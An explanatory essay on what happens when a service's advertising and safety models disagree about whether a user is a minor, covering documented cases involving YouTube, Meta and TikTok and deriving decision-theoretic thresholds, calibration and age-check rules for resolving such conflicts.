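# Which internal estimate should govern when parts of an AI system disagree about a user's age, intent or risk

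## What does it mean for a system to disagree with itself about a user?

Online services seldom know how old their users are. They have the birthday each person typed in at sign-up, and estimates that software makes from what the person watches, writes and clicks on. One service may run several such programs, and their results for the same person can differ. For example, the advertising system may classify an account as an adult's while the safety system classifies it as a probable child's. Programs can also disagree about whether someone intends fraud or is at risk of suicide. Somebody then has to decide which result determines how the service treats the person, and this is hardest when one program earns money and another protects people.

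A *protected fact* is a fact about a person on which a protection depends, such as being under 18 or intending fraud. A *component* is a part of a system that forms or uses its own *estimate* of such a fact, which may be a probability (60%) or just a label ("adult"). A *revenue component*, such as an advertising model, serves income or engagement. A *protective component*, such as a safety classifier, exists to trigger a safeguard. A system disagrees with itself when two components' estimates of the same protected fact, or the treatments that follow from them, are inconsistent, whether or not the system has a mind.

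### Where the different ages come from

The *stated age* is the age or birthday the user entered. If the user is honest, it is more accurate than any model's estimate. But misrepresenting age is common across the industry, according to Meta (2022), which built what it calls its adult classifier for that reason. The same problem is why services use *age assurance*, the umbrella term for any method of checking or estimating age, from identity documents to face scans. It is also why they use a *predicted age*, which a model infers from behaviour, content, contacts or images.

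Meta's classifier sorts users into teens (13 to 17) and adults. Engineers train it on signals such as the account's creation date and the content the person interacts with, since people in the same age group tend to interact similarly with certain content. To measure its accuracy, reviewers read posts that strongly hint at age, such as birthday posts, and label each as a teen's or an adult's, so the classifier is checked against reviewers' judgments rather than confirmed ages. Google's *Ensuring a safer online experience for U.S. kids and teens* (Brooks, 2025) describes a similar model that draws on searches and the categories of YouTube videos a person has watched. YouTube applies it regardless of the account's birthdate. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists general conversation topics, hours of use and account age among ChatGPT's signals.

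Advertising segments use similar data for a different purpose. Google's *About demographic targeting* tells advertisers that Google may take a signed-in person's age from their account settings and sometimes estimates it from the sites and apps they use. Age bands run from 18–24 to 65+, plus an "Unknown" group that is selected by default because it widens the audience. No band covers people under 18, and advertisers cannot target teenagers alone.

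Phones supply another signal, since an app can ask the operating system for the user's age range. According to Apple's *Age Range for Apps & Privacy*, an Apple device calculates the range from the birthdate on the Apple Account. The app also learns whether the user or a guardian declared the age. Google's *Understand age signals responses* describes a finer scale for Android, with four tiers ranging from an age the user supplied to a government ID combined with a selfie. The top two tiers appear only where the law requires age verification. On the lowest tier, the device signal is just another age stated by the user, entered in a different place.

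A chat model can use the conversation itself as evidence of a user's age. *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for minors in Chinese dialogues without account data, using mentions of school schedules, exams, parental restrictions or work. Much of the difficulty is in linking a cue to the right person, since a mother asking about her son's homework and an adult remembering school both use a schoolchild's vocabulary. An earlier step determines whether the system estimates age at all, so many conversations have no estimate.

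It is less clear whether an ordinary chat model has an internal estimate of its user's age when nobody has built one into it. Chen and colleagues reported in 2024 that simple classifiers trained on the internal activity of the chat model Llama-2-Chat-13B could predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with accuracies between 0.91 and 0.98. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reached the same range using only the surface wording of the users' messages, without a language model. The published accuracies therefore don't establish whether the model represents its user.

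These sources are less independent than they appear. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* lists the user's stated age as an input to the prediction, so a false birthday may distort the estimate that should catch it. Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when one cause makes several supposedly separate components wrong at the same time. Other estimates are kept separate on purpose. The terms in Google's *Play Age Signals overview* allow an app to use the Android age signal to provide age-appropriate content, but not for advertising, marketing, profiling or analytics. A developer who follows these terms can end up with an advertising model that never receives the product's best evidence of age.

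### Estimate, threshold, action

Suppose a user gives their age as 21. The service's protective model gives a 60% chance that the user is a minor, and its advertising model gives 20%. Of the service's accounts with a stated adult age, 10% belong to minors.

That last figure is a *base rate*, the share of the relevant population for whom the protected fact is true. Someone who knew only that the account's stated age was an adult's should put the chance that the user is a minor at roughly 10%. Both models give higher estimates. Even the advertising model's 20%, which seems to suggest an adult, is double the base rate.

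None of these numbers does anything yet. A *threshold* is the probability above which the system acts as if the protected fact were true, and the action is whatever it then does. With the threshold at 50%, the protective model's estimate puts the account among the minors and the advertising model's leaves it among the adults. At 15% both estimates lead to protection, and at 70% neither does. A gap between two estimates changes how the service treats someone only if a threshold falls inside it. (Where the threshold ought to lie depends on how bad each kind of error is.)

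One estimate can trigger several actions, some much more serious than others. An under-18 estimate on YouTube blocks age-restricted videos, turns off personalised ads, switches on bedtime reminders and makes a creator's new uploads private. According to Meta's *New AI-Powered Age Assurance Measures to Place Teens in Age-Appropriate Experiences* (2026), the company deactivates an account and requires proof of age if it concludes that a child under 13 may be using it. If it suspects that the user is a teenager, it applies Teen Account settings, which limit contacts and content, even if the listed birthday is an adult's. Losing an account by mistake is much worse than getting a bedtime reminder by mistake, and a company need not use the same threshold for both.

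People who conflate the three tend to argue past each other. "Our model is as accurate as yours" is a claim about estimates and settles little about actions. *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* (2024) starts from the case of two models that have nearly equal accuracy but lead to vastly different best actions for many individuals. Even close estimates can lead to different actions, since 49% and 51% fall on opposite sides of a 50% threshold.

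### Counting the errors

A *missed case* is someone who needed protection and did not get it, such as a minor treated as an adult. A *false alarm* is someone who was protected or restricted without needing it, such as an adult treated as a minor. Suppose 1,000 accounts claim to be adult and the base rate of minors is 10%, so minors hold 100 accounts and adults hold 900. If a model flags 70 of the minors and 60 of the adults, it leaves 30 missed cases and raises 60 false alarms. Although it flags 70% of the minors and fewer than 7% of the adults, 46% of the accounts it flags belong to adults. If the base rate fell to 1% and the model flagged each group at the same rate as before, it would flag 7 minors and 66 adults.

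The more familiar terms, "false positive" and "false negative", are easy to misread here because their meaning depends on which answer counts as positive. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta's $18 billion settlement bets on AI*, reported for the Associated Press that the 2026 judgment settling the claims of 48 states against Meta sets goals for false positives, meaning minors whom the system identifies as over 18. Much of the detection literature uses the terms the other way round. Zhang and colleagues, for example, treat "minor" as the positive class, so a sixteen-year-old whom the system takes for an adult is a false negative. A promise of a low false positive rate can therefore mean few missed minors or few adults mistaken for minors, depending on who makes it.

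Estimates are *calibrated* when they match frequencies. If a calibrated model gives 200 accounts a 20% chance of belonging to a minor, about 40 of them will. A model that gave a 10% chance to each of the 1,000 accounts above would be perfectly calibrated, but it couldn't help identify which ones belong to minors.

### Three kinds of disagreement

In the example account, the probabilities themselves differ, yet both models may be calibrated. Minors may hold 60% of the accounts that the protective model scores at 60% and 20% of those that the advertising model scores at 20%, and this account belongs to both groups. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) connects this with what philosophers call the reference class problem. Alice's estimated chance of dying within a year depends on whether one groups her with people of her age, blood pressure or job,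 and the data do not determine which group is right. Nor can anyone measure the probability for Alice alone, because she will either die within the year or not, just as the account holder either is or is not under 18.

Measuring the true average over a large group can resolve this kind of disagreement. Roth and colleagues prove that if two models differ substantially on many people, there is always a sizeable group on which their average predictions differ too. Checking the truth for a sample of that group must then show that at least one model is wrong. Suppose a company checks the real ages behind 1,000 accounts that the two models score at 60% and 20%, and finds 450 minors. The protective model was 15 points too high for this group and the advertising model 25 points too low. Adding 25 points to each of the advertising model's scores in the group reduces its mean squared error there (the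 average of the squared gaps between score and truth) by 0.25², or 0.0625. The company then looks for another group on which the models differ substantially. Because every correction removes some error, the process must eventually end, with the models nearly agreeing on nearly everyone.

The theorem guarantees agreement but not that the agreed scores are correct, and it assumes that someone has both scores and the correct answers for the same people. Correct ages are hard to get. Labels based on birthday posts include the reviewers' mistakes, and people who volunteer for an identity check will be disproportionately adults, because adults have the most to gain from one. The reconciled models will also still differ on a few people. For them, Roth and colleagues suggest spending more human effort, or giving the person the benefit of the doubt by using whichever prediction favours them. It is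 clear enough which prediction favours someone in a parole decision, but less clear for a sixteen-year-old who would much rather count as an adult.

Two components can also agree on the probability that a user is a teenager but act on it at different thresholds. Suppose both estimate 30%, but the content filter acts at 25% and the advertising system only at 50%. The account then gets a teenager's videos and an adult's personalised ads. More data or a better model will not resolve this, because the components already share the same estimate. Someone has to compare the harms and explain why one action should require more certainty than the other. Sometimes there is a good reason, as with deactivating an account. If the only reason is that restricting ads costs the company revenue, the disagreement is about priorities.

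Often, though, the components are estimating different things. Many parents, for example, fit the description "shops like a teenager." Google illustrates its advertising categories with a woman called Sarah, whose browser could be added to the "female" category because many of the gardening sites she visits have mostly female readers. The category records that her browsing resembles that audience's. The label "18–24" is poor evidence that a user isn't 17, since the age bands start at 18 and the component has no younger band to assign. The label "not a minor" can mislead in a similar way. Zhang and colleagues' system returns it when it finds too little evidence, and they point out that this does not verify adulthood.

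Two estimates can also disagree because one is out of date. Apple's *Deliver age-appropriate experiences in your app* explains that when a child turns 13, the device by default keeps returning "12 or under" until the anniversary of its first response to that app, so that the app cannot work out the birthday. If the app first asked in November and the child turns 13 in March, the device keeps returning "12 or under" for eight months after the birthday. If the child mentions being 13 in a chat in April, the chat contradicts the signal, though both were correct when made. Because age only increases, a correct "under 18" eventually becomes wrong, while a correct "over 18" stays correct unless the account changes hands.

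If two estimates address different questions or were made on different dates, someone has to make them comparable before choosing between them. When the dates differ, that means refreshing the older estimate. When one estimate is an advertising segment, it means checking what share of a sample of the segment's accounts belongs to minors, which turns the label into a probability that can be compared with the protective model's. In the example account, this work is already done, so both percentages are current estimates of the probability that the holder is under 18.

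A *conflict rule* fixes in advance which estimate decides when estimates differ. For the account that states 21, with 60% from one model and 20% from the other, the candidates are these:

- The most protective estimate: the 60% governs, because under a *most-protective-wins rule* any one estimate that calls for protection is enough to trigger it.
- The most accurate estimate: whichever model has the better record on such accounts, which the two percentages do not reveal.
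- A combination: a new probability that draws on both models and the base rate.
- A designated component: one that the company or the law has named beforehand, whatever the others return.
- The user's own statement: 21, and so an adult.
- A further check: neither model decides, and the service asks for an ID or a selfie.

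## What have companies done when their commercial and protective estimates of age differed?

Most of what outsiders know about how companies settle conflicting estimates of a user's age comes from lawsuits, leaked documents and former employees. The best-documented cases involve Google (which owns YouTube), Meta and TikTok. None of the evidence below is a court's finding of fact.

The American cases mostly involve the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which requires online services to get a parent's permission before collecting personal information from a child under 13. A company that concludes a user is 12 must get that permission or delete the data, but if it still believes the user is 13, it can keep collecting data without permission. Critics argue that this gives platforms a reason not to find out how old their users are, as The New York Times reported in *A Third of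 TikTok's U.S. Users May Be 14 or Under* (2020).

### A children's audience for advertisers

In September 2019 the Federal Trade Commission and New York's attorney general accused Google and YouTube of collecting children's data without parental consent. YouTube called itself a general-audience site, but Google and YouTube had told Mattel, which makes Barbie, that YouTube was "today's leader in reaching children age 6-11". They had also told Hasbro, which makes My Little Pony, that it was the "#1 website regularly visited by kids". According to the complaint, YouTube told an advertising company that it had no users under 13 and that channels on its platform therefore did not need to comply with COPPA, the children's online privacy law.

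The slides, which the FTC attached to its complaint, attribute the Mattel claim to desktop data from a 2015 Nielsen study of children. Such a study can show that many children watch YouTube but not which accounts they use, so it gave the sales team no age estimate for any particular viewer. YouTube had stronger evidence about particular channels. The complaint alleges that several channel owners had told YouTube their videos were for children, that YouTube's content rating system had identified some videos as children's, and that staff had reviewed children's videos by hand for the separate YouTube Kids app. The advertising system still served targeted ads on those channels, using cookies to track viewers. A few of the most popular channels brought in nearly $50 million this way, according to Courthouse News' account of the complaint.

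Google and YouTube agreed to pay $136 million to the FTC and $34 million to New York, a total of $170 million. Under the final order, they neither admitted nor denied the allegations. On the day of the settlement, YouTube's chief executive, Susan Wojcicki, wrote in *An update on kids and data protection on YouTube* that the site had always been for people over 13, but that a boom in family videos and the spread of shared devices had made it more likely that children were watching unsupervised.

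She also announced that YouTube would treat data from anyone watching children's content as a child's data, whatever the viewer's age. This is close to a most-protective-wins rule, because a children's label on the video outweighs an adult birthday on the account. The rule creates false alarms by design. An adult who watches a toy review alone gets no personalised ads and cannot comment. YouTube evidently thought the false alarms acceptable because these losses were small.

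The rule depends on correct labels, and YouTube gave the creator's label priority over its own machine learning. It uses machine learning to look for children's videos, but said it would override a creator only if it detected abuse or error. Creators have a financial reason to leave the label off, because the label removes personalised advertising, and Wojcicki expected a "significant business impact" on those who make family videos. Rebecca Slaughter, one of two FTC commissioners who dissented from the settlement, wanted a "technological backstop" to stop behavioural advertising to children, according to EPIC's *FTC YouTube Settlement Fails to Safeguard Children's Privacy* (2019). The reliance on creators' labels later led to another case, in which Disney paid $10 million in a settlement over its labelling of YouTube videos and had to set up a programme to review the labels. Mondaq reports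 that Disney may drop the programme if YouTube adopts age assurance that can determine the age group of every user.

Norring's testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *From the Courtroom to Congress* (2026), reproduces unsealed company documents, including a 2016 YouTube goal to become a daily tool for all children under 13. YouTube had launched YouTube Kids for that audience the year before, so the goal doesn't contradict a minimum age of 13 on the main site unless other documents show that it applied there.

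### A blank label as a proxy for teenagers

Google announced in 2021 that it would block ads targeted at under-18s based on their age, gender or interests (Gurman, 2021, *Google limits ad targeting for users under 18*). Three years later the Financial Times, citing internal documents and unnamed sources, reported that Google staff had helped Meta advertise Instagram to 13-to-17-year-olds on YouTube. The campaign ran in Canada from February to April 2024 and in the United States from May, according to Straight Arrow's summary of the story, *Meta and Google allegedly targeted teens with ads*. Because Google's age bands start at 18, the campaign targeted the "unknown" group, people whose age or other details Google had not identified. Engadget reported that Google staff proposed this group to Meta.

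A blank label can identify people because of who already has a label. Suppose a video site has 1,000 viewers, 200 of them minors, and its advertising system puts 700 of the 800 adults into age bands. It has no band for minors, so the "unknown" group contains all 200 of them and the 100 remaining adults. An advertiser who buys only "unknown" reaches an audience that is two-thirds minors, although minors are only a fifth of the viewers and the system has not classified any of them as minors. (In practice some minors will have claimed an adult birthday and landed in an adult band, which weakens the effect.)

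Accounts of the Financial Times story differ on what Google knew, so it is uncertain how well the real group worked as a proxy. Straight Arrow reports that the "unknown" users were mostly under 18. The News Media Association, the British newspaper industry's trade body, writes in its case study *FT Investigation* (2025) that Google's internal data suggested the group "skewed" that way. Marketing-Interactive reports that app downloads and online activity let Google determine "with a high degree of confidence" that the group included under-18s. That last claim is much weaker than the first, since almost any large group of YouTube viewers will include some teenagers.

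Google replied, "We prohibit ads being personalized to people under 18, period," according to ConsumerAffairs' *Google reportedly allowed Meta to target underage YouTubers with ads*. The statement and the newspaper's report could both be true, because an ad shown to everyone in a mostly teenage group isn't personalised to any one teenager, and the advertising system has no formal age estimate for any of them. However, Engadget notes that Google also has a policy against targeting by proxy, which is closer to what the newspaper alleged.

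Adweek, a trade magazine, later reported that three unnamed ad buyers said Google's sales representatives had suggested the "unknown" group as a possible way to reach teenagers. Adweek said it had seen documents supporting their account. According to TechYes, Google replied that the group can include people who are not signed in or who have turned off personalised advertising. Many of those people are presumably adults, so this is a fair objection to treating everyone in the group as a teenager, but it doesn't explain why a sales representative would recommend the group to someone trying to reach teenagers.

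The dispute over the Instagram campaign never reached a court. Google cancelled the campaign and opened an investigation after the Financial Times confronted the company. Until then, Google had in effect treated the lack of an age estimate for some users as permission to advertise to them, even though some of its staff apparently had other evidence about who those users were.

### Estimates that never reached a safeguard

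TikTok asks users for their birthday when they register. In the United States, those who give an age under 13 get a separate version of the app, in which they cannot share videos or personal information. By 2020 the company was also estimating users' ages. Current and former employees told The New York Times that it ran facial recognition on profile pictures and videos, and compared people's activity and contacts with those of users whose ages it had already estimated. Mistakes in the earlier estimates could carry over into the later ones. In July 2020 TikTok classified 18 million of its 49 million daily US users as 14 or younger and about 20 million as older, and had no age for the rest.

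The 18 million includes 13- and 14-year-olds, who are allowed to use TikTok. The employees said the company used the classes mainly for corporate strategy. Its policy staff also used them to write rules for moderators, such as what to do when an underage user is talking to an adult. But one former employee said TikTok did not use the classes to automatically restrict the videos of suspected under-13s or to ask their parents for consent. TikTok declined to comment on the numbers but said "age-modeling" was standard practice in the industry and helped its safety team protect younger teenagers. The former employee and TikTok could both be right if the safety team used the totals to write general rules and nobody used the estimates to act on individual accounts.

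*TikTok failed to bar users it suspected to be under 13*, an investigation by the German site netzpolitik.org, describes how human moderators estimated users' ages in Europe. Two sources with insight into TikTok's moderation there said that, until at least the end of 2019, moderators sorted users by appearance into "Whitelist+" (15 or older), "Whitelist" (13 or older) and "Blacklist" (younger than 13). TikTok limited how many people saw videos from blacklisted accounts but did not automatically suspend them. Moderators could refer conspicuous cases to a team in Beijing that could block the account. TikTok replied that it promptly suspends an account if it becomes aware that the user is under 13. If both the sources and TikTok are right, TikTok did not treat a trained moderator's judgment that someone looked under 13 as awareness. The estimate reached a protective component, but led to a milder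 action than TikTok's rules promised.

The US government made a similar charge when it sued TikTok in 2024. According to LexBlog's summary, the complaint alleges that TikTok ignored accounts its own moderators had flagged as children's, and that its policies allowed deletion only under rigid criteria, such as a user's explicit admission of age. Reviewers also had too little time to check even those criteria. Fortune (2024) quotes a 2021 internal chat in which, after the company had failed to delete children's accounts, a compliance employee wrote "We can get in trouble" because of COPPA. TikTok responded that it was proud of its record and proactively removes suspected underage users.

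TikTok could have acted on less certain evidence than deletion requires by moving a flagged account into the walled-off version or asking the user for proof of age. A demanding test makes some sense for deletion itself, since a moderator's impression of someone's face is weak grounds for destroying years of videos. When parents asked for a deletion, TikTok could require them to sign an affidavit that they were the parents, which IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, says seems designed to stop fraudulent requests.

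A group of states sued Meta in October 2023, alleging that the company used its knowledge of children's ages commercially but neglected to use it for enforcement. A less redacted version of their complaint came out that November. According to JURIST's *unredacted lawsuit alleges Meta purposely designed social media platforms to attract children*, the states allege that Meta received millions of complaints about accounts belonging to under-13s and deactivated only a small portion of those accounts. An unnamed executive reportedly complained that the company freely identified and used children's data for profit, but did not use it to find and deactivate their accounts. Meta replied that the complaint "mischaracterizes our work using selective quotes and cherry-picked documents".

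If the executive was right, this is the clearest case of a company using an age estimate for revenue but not for protection. But JURIST only paraphrases the remark, which the states picked from a longer exchange. Comparing reports with closures is also less informative than it looks, because some reports are mistaken or malicious and several may concern the same account. Suppose users report 100 different accounts and 30 belong to children. If the company closes 30 of them, it may have caught every child or none. Judging Meta's record would require knowing how many of the reported accounts belonged to children.

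Norring's documents include a more direct statement. A 2023 Meta document discusses a decision to "not trigger age verification" in certain instances because of "the potential revenue impact it can cause". Meta seems to have doubted some users' ages enough to consider checking them, and the possible loss of revenue counted against doing so. It isn't clear from the quoted fragment which instances these were, how many accounts they covered or whether the users were suspected teenagers or under-13s.

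### Denying an estimate, or avoiding one

When regulators asked TikTok whether it had models that could identify or remove under-13 accounts, it said it "didn't have any U13 models online". According to Norring's packet, this was false, and the deposition of Wenjia Zhu, TikTok's global head of research and development, confirmed it. Also according to the packet, employees did not correct the error after TikTok realised it, and worried that European or US regulators who learned the truth might make the company "delete a large volume" of under-13 users. This is the best-supported example of a company denying to regulators that it had an estimate, because the evidence includes both documents and sworn testimony, although a campaigner selected the passages. TikTok's general position, in its reply to the 2024 suit, is that it voluntarily removes suspected underage users.

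A company that never estimates a user's age has no estimate to deny. In 2020, Meta employees writing a survey question about age discussed why they couldn't include an option for under-13s. One explained that "we can't ask if they're under 13" because the company would then have to delete the account. Another suggested adding "other" to the list of ages. A colleague had already received "a hard no" to that idea, because the listed bands would cover everyone 13 and older, making "other" a proxy for being under 13. The following year, another Meta employee left 10-to-12-year-olds out of a research project, partly from concern about "risks of disclosure".

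Arturo Béjar described the same attitude under oath in August 2026, when he testified for four of the states that had sued Meta in 2023. He had been an engineering director at Facebook until 2015 and returned as a safety contractor from 2019 to 2021. He said Instagram took a "don't ask, don't tell" approach to under-13s, and that his own research had found "tens of thousands" of them (Ortutay, 2026, *Former Meta engineer says Instagram took a 'don't ask, don't tell' approach*). He told the jury that Meta had one of the world's most sophisticated systems for detecting fake accounts but "no goals, no metrics" for finding and checking suspected under-13s. By contrast, performance reviews and pay for staff who worked on user-facing products depended mostly on how many people used the products and for how long.

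Béjar's testimony is more useful than an isolated chat message because he explained how the incentives worked, and Meta's lawyers could question him. But he testified for one side, gave his own perception of the company's attitude, and had no inside view of the company after 2021. Meta rejected the states' claims. Its lawyer, Paul Schmidt, acknowledged in his opening remarks that some people sign up with false birthdays but said the company takes enforcing its age limits seriously, according to ABC News' *Meta defends its child safety efforts* (2026).

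### What the documents leave out

Norring's packet contains, by its own description, a small fraction of the documents now public. She chose them to persuade Congress to act after her son died from a counterfeit pill supplied by a dealer he had met through Snapchat. Selecting documents to make a case can change what they seem to mean. In a TikTok chat from June 2023, one employee remarks that 85% of "teen" users are "age gated 18+", and another replies that this is "precisely why we don't want to age restrict the FP roles". The packet presents the exchange as TikTok going out of its way to avoid a known problem. But FP stands for Family Pairing, the feature parents use to supervise a teenager's account, and "teen" may simply mean the accounts in the teenager's role. If so, restricting that role to accounts with a teenage birthdate would have cut most supervised teenagers off from their parents'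 controls, and the employees had a protective reason to avoid it.

The chat would still be evidence of a conflict on that reading, because a parent who links to an account as a teenager's contradicts its adult birthday and is probably right. But the chat doesn't show whether TikTok's advertising and content systems kept using the birthday, which would then be the important question.

Other material is available only at second hand. In 2024, Kentucky Public Radio published excerpts from the redacted parts of the state's complaint against TikTok, and a judge then sealed the whole complaint at the attorney general's request. NPR's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024) covers the redacted parts, which are mostly the state's summaries of TikTok's internal studies and messages rather than the documents themselves.

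None of this evidence includes error rates for the estimates that the companies ignored. TikTok's figure of 18 million came from a model, and The New York Times had no confirmed ages to compare it with. A company may have been right to ignore a poor estimate but was wrong to ignore a good one, and the documents seldom show which kind it had. The evidence includes almost no adults whom a platform wrongly restricted, because lawyers suing over harm to children have little reason to look for them. A company that always let its protective estimate decide would also be less likely to face such a suit.

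Companies sometimes fail to act because they lack staff, rather than to protect advertising revenue. In 2021 an employee of Snap, the company behind Snapchat, asked why moderators were not passing on videos that clearly involved underage children. The employee was told there would be "a ton of content" and that the trust and safety team "would not be able to take this on right now". Snap already had evidence of age and a team responsible for acting on it, so a different rule for resolving conflicting estimates would not have helped those children unless the company had also hired more reviewers.

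## How sure must a system be before it protects someone?

A service has to act before it is certain, or it will miss many of the people it ought to protect, but it will restrict nearly everyone if it acts on the slightest suspicion. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, gives a formula for how sure the service should be. The formula uses the probability that someone needs protection, how bad a false alarm is and how bad a missed case is.

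### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that a user is a minor, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed case. If the service protects the user, it makes a mistake only if the user is an adult, which has probability 1 − p. The expected cost, meaning the average over many such users, is therefore (1 − p) × F. If the service doesn't protect the user, it makes a mistake only if the user is a minor, so the expected cost is p × M. Protecting is the cheaper choice when

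(1 − p) × F < p × M.

Adding p × F to both sides gives F < p × (F + M), and dividing by F + M gives

p > F / (F + M).

The right-hand side is the threshold, and it depends only on how bad a missed case is relative to a false alarm. If a missed case is r times as bad, the threshold is 1 / (1 + r). Whoever sets it has to compare a child's distress with an adult's inconvenience, but doesn't have to put a dollar figure on either.

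Elkan (2001) set out this result for machine learning in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. Standard algorithms maximized accuracy and so used a 50% threshold that no one had chosen. He pointed out that it can be right to act as if something were true when it is probably false. For example, a bank can reasonably refuse a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate. The underlying theory is much older, and Wald (1949) gave it a general mathematical form in *Statistical Decision Functions*.

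Elkan also describes an easy mistake in setting the costs. The cost table for a well-known dataset of German loan applicants assigns 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to rejecting someone who would have repaid, and 0 to rejecting someone who would have defaulted. But the bank has the same amount of money after rejecting either applicant, so the last two costs should be equal. The table's makers had measured them from different baselines.

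To avoid this mistake with age, F should be how much worse off everyone is when an adult gets the restrictions than when the same adult doesn't. M should be how much worse off everyone is when a minor goes without the protection than when the same minor gets it. Any harm the protection does to the minor, such as cutting a sixteen-year-old off from a support forum, makes M smaller.

### When the disagreement matters

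For the example account, the protective model estimates a 60% chance that the user is a minor, and the advertising model estimates 20%. If a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm (M = 9, F = 1), the threshold for protecting the user is 10%, and both estimates are above it. At 60%, the expected harm is 0.4 if the system protects the user and 5.4 if it doesn't. At 20%, the figures are 0.8 and 1.8. The two teams may still disagree about the number, but either estimate leads the system to protect the user.

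If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50% and the choice of estimate decides how the service treats the user.

| Missed case compared with false alarm | Threshold | At 60% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as bad | 67% | Don't protect | Don't protect |
| Equally bad | 50% | Protect | Don't protect |
| Twice as bad | 33% | Protect | Don't protect |
| Nine times as bad | 10% | Protect | Protect |
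| Nineteen times as bad | 5% | Protect | Protect |

The estimates for this account lead to different decisions only if a missed case is between two-thirds as bad and four times as bad as a false alarm, because only then does the threshold fall between them. A company that is confident a missed case is more than four times as bad doesn't need to know the exact ratio or which model is better. If the ratio is within that range, the company has to pick one estimate or merge them.

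The threshold also depends on the action. For a bedtime reminder, a missed case might be 99 times as bad as a false alarm, which puts the threshold at 1%. For deleting an account, the two errors might be equally bad, which puts it at 50%. If two estimates are both above 1% but only one is above 50%, they would lead to the same decision about the reminder but different decisions about the deletion.

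### Asking for more evidence

A service can also put off the decision and ask for an ID or a selfie. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the best rule for a pattern recognition system that may decline to classify a case. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, state the rule as abstaining when the expected loss from the best available decision exceeds the loss from abstaining.

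With F = 1, M = 9 and a 60% chance that the user is a minor, the best immediate decision is to protect, with an expected harm of 0.4. A perfect check would remove that harm, so asking the user for proof is worthwhile if doing so is less than 40% as bad as wrongly treating an adult as a minor.

At 20%, protecting at once has an expected loss of 0.8, so a perfect check is worth up to 0.8. The two models' estimates can therefore lead to different decisions about checking even when they lead to the same decision about protecting. If checking carries a loss of 0.5, the advertising model's estimate favours asking for proof, while the protective model's favours restricting the account straight away.

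Doctors face the same choice between treating a patient, testing further and doing neither. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two probability thresholds, and testing is worthwhile only between them. For a perfect age check with a loss of 0.5, the lower threshold is 0.5/9, or about 6%, and the upper one is 50%. When the system can check age, a conflict between estimates matters if either threshold lies between those estimates.

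Real checks make mistakes, and facial age estimation tends to be least accurate for teenagers and young adults, according to *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026). *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), which studies when a model should pass a case to a human reviewer, adds the expected cost of the reviewer's mistakes to the cost of the review. Suppose a check is right 95% of the time for minors and adults alike. If there is a 60% chance that the user is a minor, the check's mistakes have an expected cost of 0.05 × (0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 1), or 0.29. The check is worth using only if it costs less than 0.11.

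In decision theory, information is valuable only if it could change what someone does. A check that is right 90% of the time isn't worth buying at any price, because an adult result lowers the chance that the user is a minor only from 60% to about 14%. That is still above the 10% threshold, so the service should protect the user whatever the result. A check that is right 95% of the time could change the decision, because an adult result lowers the chance to about 7%, which is below the threshold.

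An age check burdens users as well as costing the service a vendor's fee. In *Reconceptualizing Age Assurance as a Sociotechnical Problem*, a review of 85 publications on children's age assurance, Ma, Dumaru and colleagues (2026) point out that proof of age often means collecting identifiable data from every user. Some adults have no suitable document or won't upload one, so asking them for proof may amount to a refusal. The service must also decide how to treat the user while it waits. At M = 9F, both estimates for the example account favour applying the protections in the meantime.

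Checks can also come in stages. *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick, 1949) analyzes choices in which one can act at any point or pay for another observation. A service might begin with a selfie and ask for an ID only if the age estimated from the selfie is near the threshold.

Sometimes a company can't estimate what a check costs but knows how many it can carry out. Franc and colleagues prove that fixing the share of cases the system must decide by itself leads to the same kind of rule as assigning a cost to each check. The system refers the cases in which deciding now has the highest expected loss. With M = 9F and accurate reviewers, those are the accounts nearest 10%. An overloaded team like the one at Snap would do better to review these doubtful accounts and let the system protect the obvious children automatically.

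Chow's rule gives the best balance between errors and referrals when the probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule may not do so when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

### Keeping revenue out of the probability

What a user buys can be evidence of age, since few children order printer toner, but the revenue the company would lose by finding out has no bearing on whether the user is under 18. If lost revenue is a reason to tolerate more missed cases, it belongs in F or M, where other people can see it and object.

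An estimate is also reusable if it isn't adjusted for the harm a wrong decision would do. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes that users of a calibrated classifier know how to move the threshold when the relative harm of false positives and false negatives changes. The same age estimate can then be used for both the bedtime reminder and the account deletion, with a different threshold for each. An estimate that has been adjusted for harm suits at most one action, and it won't match users' real ages when checked against them.

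Revenue goals can unintentionally bias the probability, for example through the training labels. Suppose reviewers who label birthday posts are told to mark doubtful cases as adults because the advertising team wants a large adult audience. The model will learn to do this too. It may still look calibrated, because engineers test it against labels from the same reviewers.

Engineers can also weight some errors more heavily than others during training. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) lists this among the traditional ways of handling unequal costs. If mistakes about adults count w times as much as mistakes about minors, a model that would have given a probability of p will instead give roughly

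p / (p + w × (1 − p)).

With w = 6, a 60% estimate becomes 0.6 / (0.6 + 2.4), or 20%. The two models in the example could therefore have learned the same thing about the account. The advertising model's 20% would be the protective model's 60% adjusted by a penalty for losing adult customers, but the difference would look like a disagreement about the facts to anyone comparing the outputs.

Including each adult in the training data six times has much the same effect. Elkan gives a formula for how probabilities shift when the mix of examples changes, and someone who knows the weight can reverse it to recover the 60%. He recommends training on the data as they are and accounting afterwards for how serious each kind of error is.

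Protective teams can make the same mistake in the other direction. If engineers count mistakes about minors nine times as heavily in training and then apply the 10% threshold, the model flags anyone whose true probability is above about 1.2%. That threshold would be right if a missed case were 81 times as bad as a false alarm, but nobody chose that ratio. *The threshold model revisited* warns of similar double counting in medicine, where the same health outcomes can enter both the probabilities and the values attached to them.

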